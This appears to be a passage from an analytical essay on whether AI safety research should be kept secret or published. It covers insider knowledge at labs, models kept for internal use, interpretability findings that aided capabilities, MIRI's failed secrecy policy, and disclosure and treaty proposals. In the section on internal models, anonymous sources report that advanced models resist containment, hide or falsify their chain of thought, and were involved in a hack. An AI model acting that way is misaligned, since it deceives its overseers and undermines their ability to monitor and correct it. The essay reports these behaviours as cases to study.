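In the earlier five-ingredient example, publishing one ingredient instead of three lengthened the lead from seven months to 13. The longer lead allows more safety work only if safety researchers keep working at more than 54% of their former speed (7 ÷ 13).

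Nobody has measured how much secrecy slows safety research. The best evidence is an informed guess about how much insiders know that outsiders don't.

### What insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders tried to estimate the value of working inside a leading AI company. They write for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Buck imagined a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn some months later, and asked how many months ahead it would have to see to be as useful for making AI safe as the job. He guessed 2.5 months, and most of the company staff he asked gave similar answers.

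That is a short delay. Buck thinks open-weight models already reveal much of what matters about training, and that most of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on the details companies hide. But he is unusually well connected. He talks to lab staff all the time, and some of them tell him things that sound like leaks. A researcher without those contacts would be further behind. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of working with a company's newest models, which may matter more to someone who runs experiments.

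He thinks the most useful thing insiders know is how companies train their models to behave well, including which problems come up and how staff deal with them. For example, companies publish very little about how they do "character training", which shapes a model's personality and values. He considers secret algorithms less important, with a few exceptions such as o1 and Chinchilla's lesson about model size and data. He says people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew that lesson before DeepMind published it. If so, the paper helped DeepMind's closest rivals less than the public record suggests, and mainly helped everyone else, including outsiders trying to predict how fast AI would improve.

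A delay of 2.5 months would use up about a fifth of a 13-month lead but more than half of a four-month one. Buck and Anders also expect the delay to grow when information matters most. Competition currently pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. A company that was sure of its lead, and whose AI was speeding up its research, could wait longer to release them. Two months of progress might then be enough to make an outsider's research irrelevant.

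### Models that stay inside the lab

Many researchers expect companies to keep models that could considerably speed up AI research for internal use. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such models, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as company culture or government intervention. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for a looser claim that companies or governments will increasingly reserve such abilities for themselves.

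Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample is small and not random, and an AI model sorted their answers into categories. The reasons people gave are more informative than the counts. As reasons to hold a model back, twelve mentioned the advantage over competitors, and ten said that a chip serving customers can't do research. One thought that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. But ten said that labs need revenue and investors, which makes it expensive to hold a model back.

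By November 2026, some employees had a different reason for keeping models internal. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff want to reserve these models for internal use, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't estimate what share of employees agree with them. Neither company denied the concern in the replies she reports. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow releases.

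The spokesperson is right about that. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An unreleased model is also likely to help build the next one, so an unnoticed fault could affect its successors. Outsiders do see some of what these models produce. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model, but they learn almost nothing from it about whether the model follows instructions when nobody is watching.

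Outside researchers can study released models instead, which works well if those models have the same faults as the labs' internal ones, but they may not. Labs have relied on reading a model's chain of thought to catch bad behaviour, but Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If the weaker released models don't do this, outside researchers can't easily practise detecting it.

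A lab can give evaluators access to a dangerous model or report on it to a government, and either is better than releasing the model just so outsiders can study it. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some kind of transparency. Buck and Anders note that a California law, SB 53, makes companies report to the state's emergency services office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. But each company writes its own report, so officials who can't test the model still depend on what the company's staff looked for.

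Bostrom argued that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about whether a system works. One reason is that to show a model will never help with an attack, a company has to rule out failures that its tests may have missed or the model may have concealed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten published alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. These papers were public, yet hardly anyone seems to have checked them. Openness makes outside checks possible, but researchers also need funding and credit for doing them.

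### Safety results that make AI more capable

Safety research sometimes helps people build more capable systems, which gives labs a reason to withhold some of it, even though publishing it all would avoid much of this harm. Learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, made chatbots good enough to sell. *Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a trained model, has also helped make systems more capable, but to a lesser extent.

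In 2022 Anthropic researchers described *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If a story has mentioned "Captain Okoye" and the word "Captain" appears again, an induction head finds the word that followed it last time, "Okoye", and makes that word more likely to come next. The discovery helped explain how models learn from the text in their prompt. It also helped another group design H3, an alternative to the transformer.

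A transformer compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text takes about four times as much computation for that step. H3 belongs to a family called state space models, which carry forward a compressed summary of the text, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the text's length. Earlier models in this family were bad at recalling specific details. H3's designers used research on induction heads to sketch how a small transformer could recall such details, and then built a way to do it into H3.

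*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines this episode and concludes that H3 and a successor called Hyena probably won't bring advanced AI much closer. Its author also thought designs of this kind were unlikely to become the best available, but took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously afterwards. These designs have since done better than the author expected, and companies including Nvidia and IBM have released models that combine attention with Mamba, a design descended from H3. It is hard to know how much interpretability contributed to this, because H3's designers had already been working on state space models for some time.

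People who want more interpretability research count the same link as a success. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University responds to the complaint that the field hasn't improved AI systems. He cites induction heads and the better state space models that followed, as well as researchers who used a method for examining an image classifier to find a better classifier in 2013.

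Nate Soares, who led MIRI for years, draws the opposite lesson in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports the research but wants people to stop publishing findings that could significantly advance capabilities. Others who share his worry add that it seems easier to improve a network than to understand it, so a paper about how networks work may help capabilities work more than safety work. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* saw no reason to treat interpretability as especially risky, but thought researchers should probably hold back a particular result if they strongly suspect it would advance capabilities.

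The post concludes that the answer depends on how much a particular result helps alignment compared with capabilities. Suppose that transformative AI is 24 months away and the necessary safety work will take 30 months. A paper that saves four months of safety work and brings AI two months closer reduces the shortfall from six months to four. If the paper instead saves two months and brings AI four months closer, the shortfall grows to eight.

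The months saved for safety work matter only if the developer who builds the system uses the results. If the inventor of a training method that makes models safer keeps it secret, other developers can't use it on their own models. Publishing the work on learning from human feedback was therefore probably right, even though it helped companies sell chatbots. An account of how transformers recall names doesn't make any model safer by itself, so researchers could reasonably have shown it to other safety researchers first and published it later.

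This is much harder to judge in advance. Researchers can test whether a new safety method also raises a model's general abilities, and such a test would probably have shown that human feedback does. It would have missed induction heads, because their discovery didn't change any model until somebody else used it to design one.

### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

MIRI had already made secrecy its default in November 2018, when Nate Soares's *2018 Update* announced that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous AI work.

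MIRI's staff were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. They wanted a method that people could understand and align from the start. Soares said they couldn't predict whether success would also help others build powerful AI, and he compared the possibilities to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower limit for each answer, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety discovery like it would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't recognise pictures of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop programs that do. A safety discovery like that could help others build powerful AI.

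Soares's other main reason for secrecy was psychological. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea might turn out to be dangerous years later, so they shied away from whole areas of thought, possibly including the ones they most needed to explore. At retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, they reported thinking more freely. Secrecy let them have an idea first and worry later about whether to share it. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and helped them very little.

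He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and it would lose some collaborators. He still predicted that the policy would speed up the research considerably overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the secret project had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares couldn't tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flawed theory. Outsiders could tell even less, because they hadn't seen the work. MIRI published some theoretical research during this period, but warned that it was not representative of the rest.

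Ambitious research often fails in public too, so the failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake. But outside critics are most useful for finding flaws in a theory, and a flawed theory was one of the three explanations Soares couldn't rule out. Years later, an employee giving a personal opinion still thought MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

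Donors had trouble with the policy from the start. One donor, who reviewed AI safety groups every year, pointed out that an organisation with nothing worth publishing could give the same explanation for not publishing as one with dangerous secrets. The reviewer suggested that large donors read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. The reviewer also worried that a field that hid its best work would look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

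Secrecy could also make it harder for colleagues to discuss their work. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she and others were told not to ask one another about their projects, because someone might have to admit to working on a secret one. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. This is one person's account of the time before the formal policy, and it describes a very different atmosphere from the retreats at which researchers felt free to say anything.

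*Thoughts on the weapon of openness* argues that secrecy tends to outlast its usefulness. Early successes persuade an organisation to keep its work secret, and the secrecy then hides its decline. MIRI announced its own failure, but a company with customers and shareholders would find that harder, especially if the failed project was meant to make its product safe.

The policy probably protected very little. Soares wrote in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to producing human-level AI, MIRI's work was less likely to affect how people built it. Deep learning kept improving, and MIRI's alternative didn't work. The argument that privacy helps researchers think freely has held up better, but a group can get most of that benefit by keeping drafts private for a few months and then deciding what to publish.

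### Sharing some results and withholding others

Labs and governments have several options between publishing everything and MIRI's policy. These options differ in who decides and how early they could take effect.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Could it start before the key insights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety methods and withhold capability methods | Each lab | Yes, for results that nobody has published yet |
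| Give some outsiders more access than others | The lab, or a review committee | Yes, one study at a time |
| Share results within a closed network | The network's members | Yes, if they trust one another before the danger is obvious |
| Forbid some research by law | A body set up by governments | Only if governments agree in time |

The first is close to what several labs say they do now. A lab can start without anyone's permission, but nobody can correct it if it misclassifies a result, for example by calling an embarrassing safety result commercially sensitive. Even an honest lab would have trouble separating safety work from capabilities work, because companies combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. Buck and Anders think the details of how they do this may be quite important for safety. These details may also be what outsiders most want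 to know, but a lab could hardly publish them without revealing something about how it trains for capability.

Navaie has proposed rules for how much access different people should have to alignment research. Like Yudkowsky, he calls his scheme a disclosure ladder, but his is about how outsiders can check a safety claim. At the most open of its four levels, researchers publish code, tests and results, along with any data they can legally share. At the next, they remove dangerous details, such as prompts that break a model's safeguards, and record why. At the third, only vetted outsiders see the sensitive material. At the last, researchers announce that they are withholding something and release it once the risk has fallen.

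A committee that included the study's leader, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would approve each restriction. The committee would have to write down who might misuse the material, how likely and how harmful that would be, and when to reconsider the restriction. A public log would list the committee members and the kind of material withheld. Anyone could appeal, and at least half the members of the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new. Navaie compares this to the way drug companies publish their trial plans and data on side effects without revealing how to make the drug.

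These rules would make it harder for a lab to withhold a bad result by citing a vague danger. But the study's leader helps decide whether their own secrecy is justified, and a company may use its internal safety team instead of the outside expert, although stronger safety claims would still need a named outside reviewer. Vetted outsiders can also leak. A larger limitation is that the scheme covers only research that makes claims about safety. Google's researchers would have had no reason to bring a machine translation paper to such a committee in 2017, so they would have published the transformer anyway. The proposal could start immediately and would help outsiders check a lab's claims, but it would do little to preserve lead time.

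In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares supports a closed network across organisations, whose members would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. A safety method could then reach several labs without becoming public. Members can speak more openly if each has written rules about what to pass on. However, it is hard to check that members keep their promise, especially after they change jobs. The network also has to stay small to limit leaks.

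Such a network would be easiest to set up early, while only a few groups are working on the problem, but that is when they see the least need for it. Szilard's circle faced this difficulty in 1939. Today's labs would also have to cooperate with their competitors.

A law would bind people who refuse to join. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have governments look for forbidden research by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. The treaty would still allow medium-sized training runs, but inspectors would check that they use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

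The treaty's technical body would have to decide what to forbid, which would be hard for work like interpretability. Too narrow a ban might miss an advance as important as the transformer in a field nobody was watching, while too broad a ban would stop the safety research that the treaty is supposed to make time for. Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues saw a similar problem with "red lines", limits on AI that should set off a strong response. One pointed out that the more concrete a limit is, the less closely it matches the danger people care about. The body's own experts would also need to understand the forbidden methods, which would make them an obvious target for spies.

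No government has adopted the draft, and its supporters don't present the details as final. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law. But a treaty that also limited computing power could restrain developers even after the key insights were public, which none of the other arrangements can do. It might also make some safety research easier to share, because an interpretability paper is less dangerous to publish if its readers are not allowed to use it to train a more powerful model.
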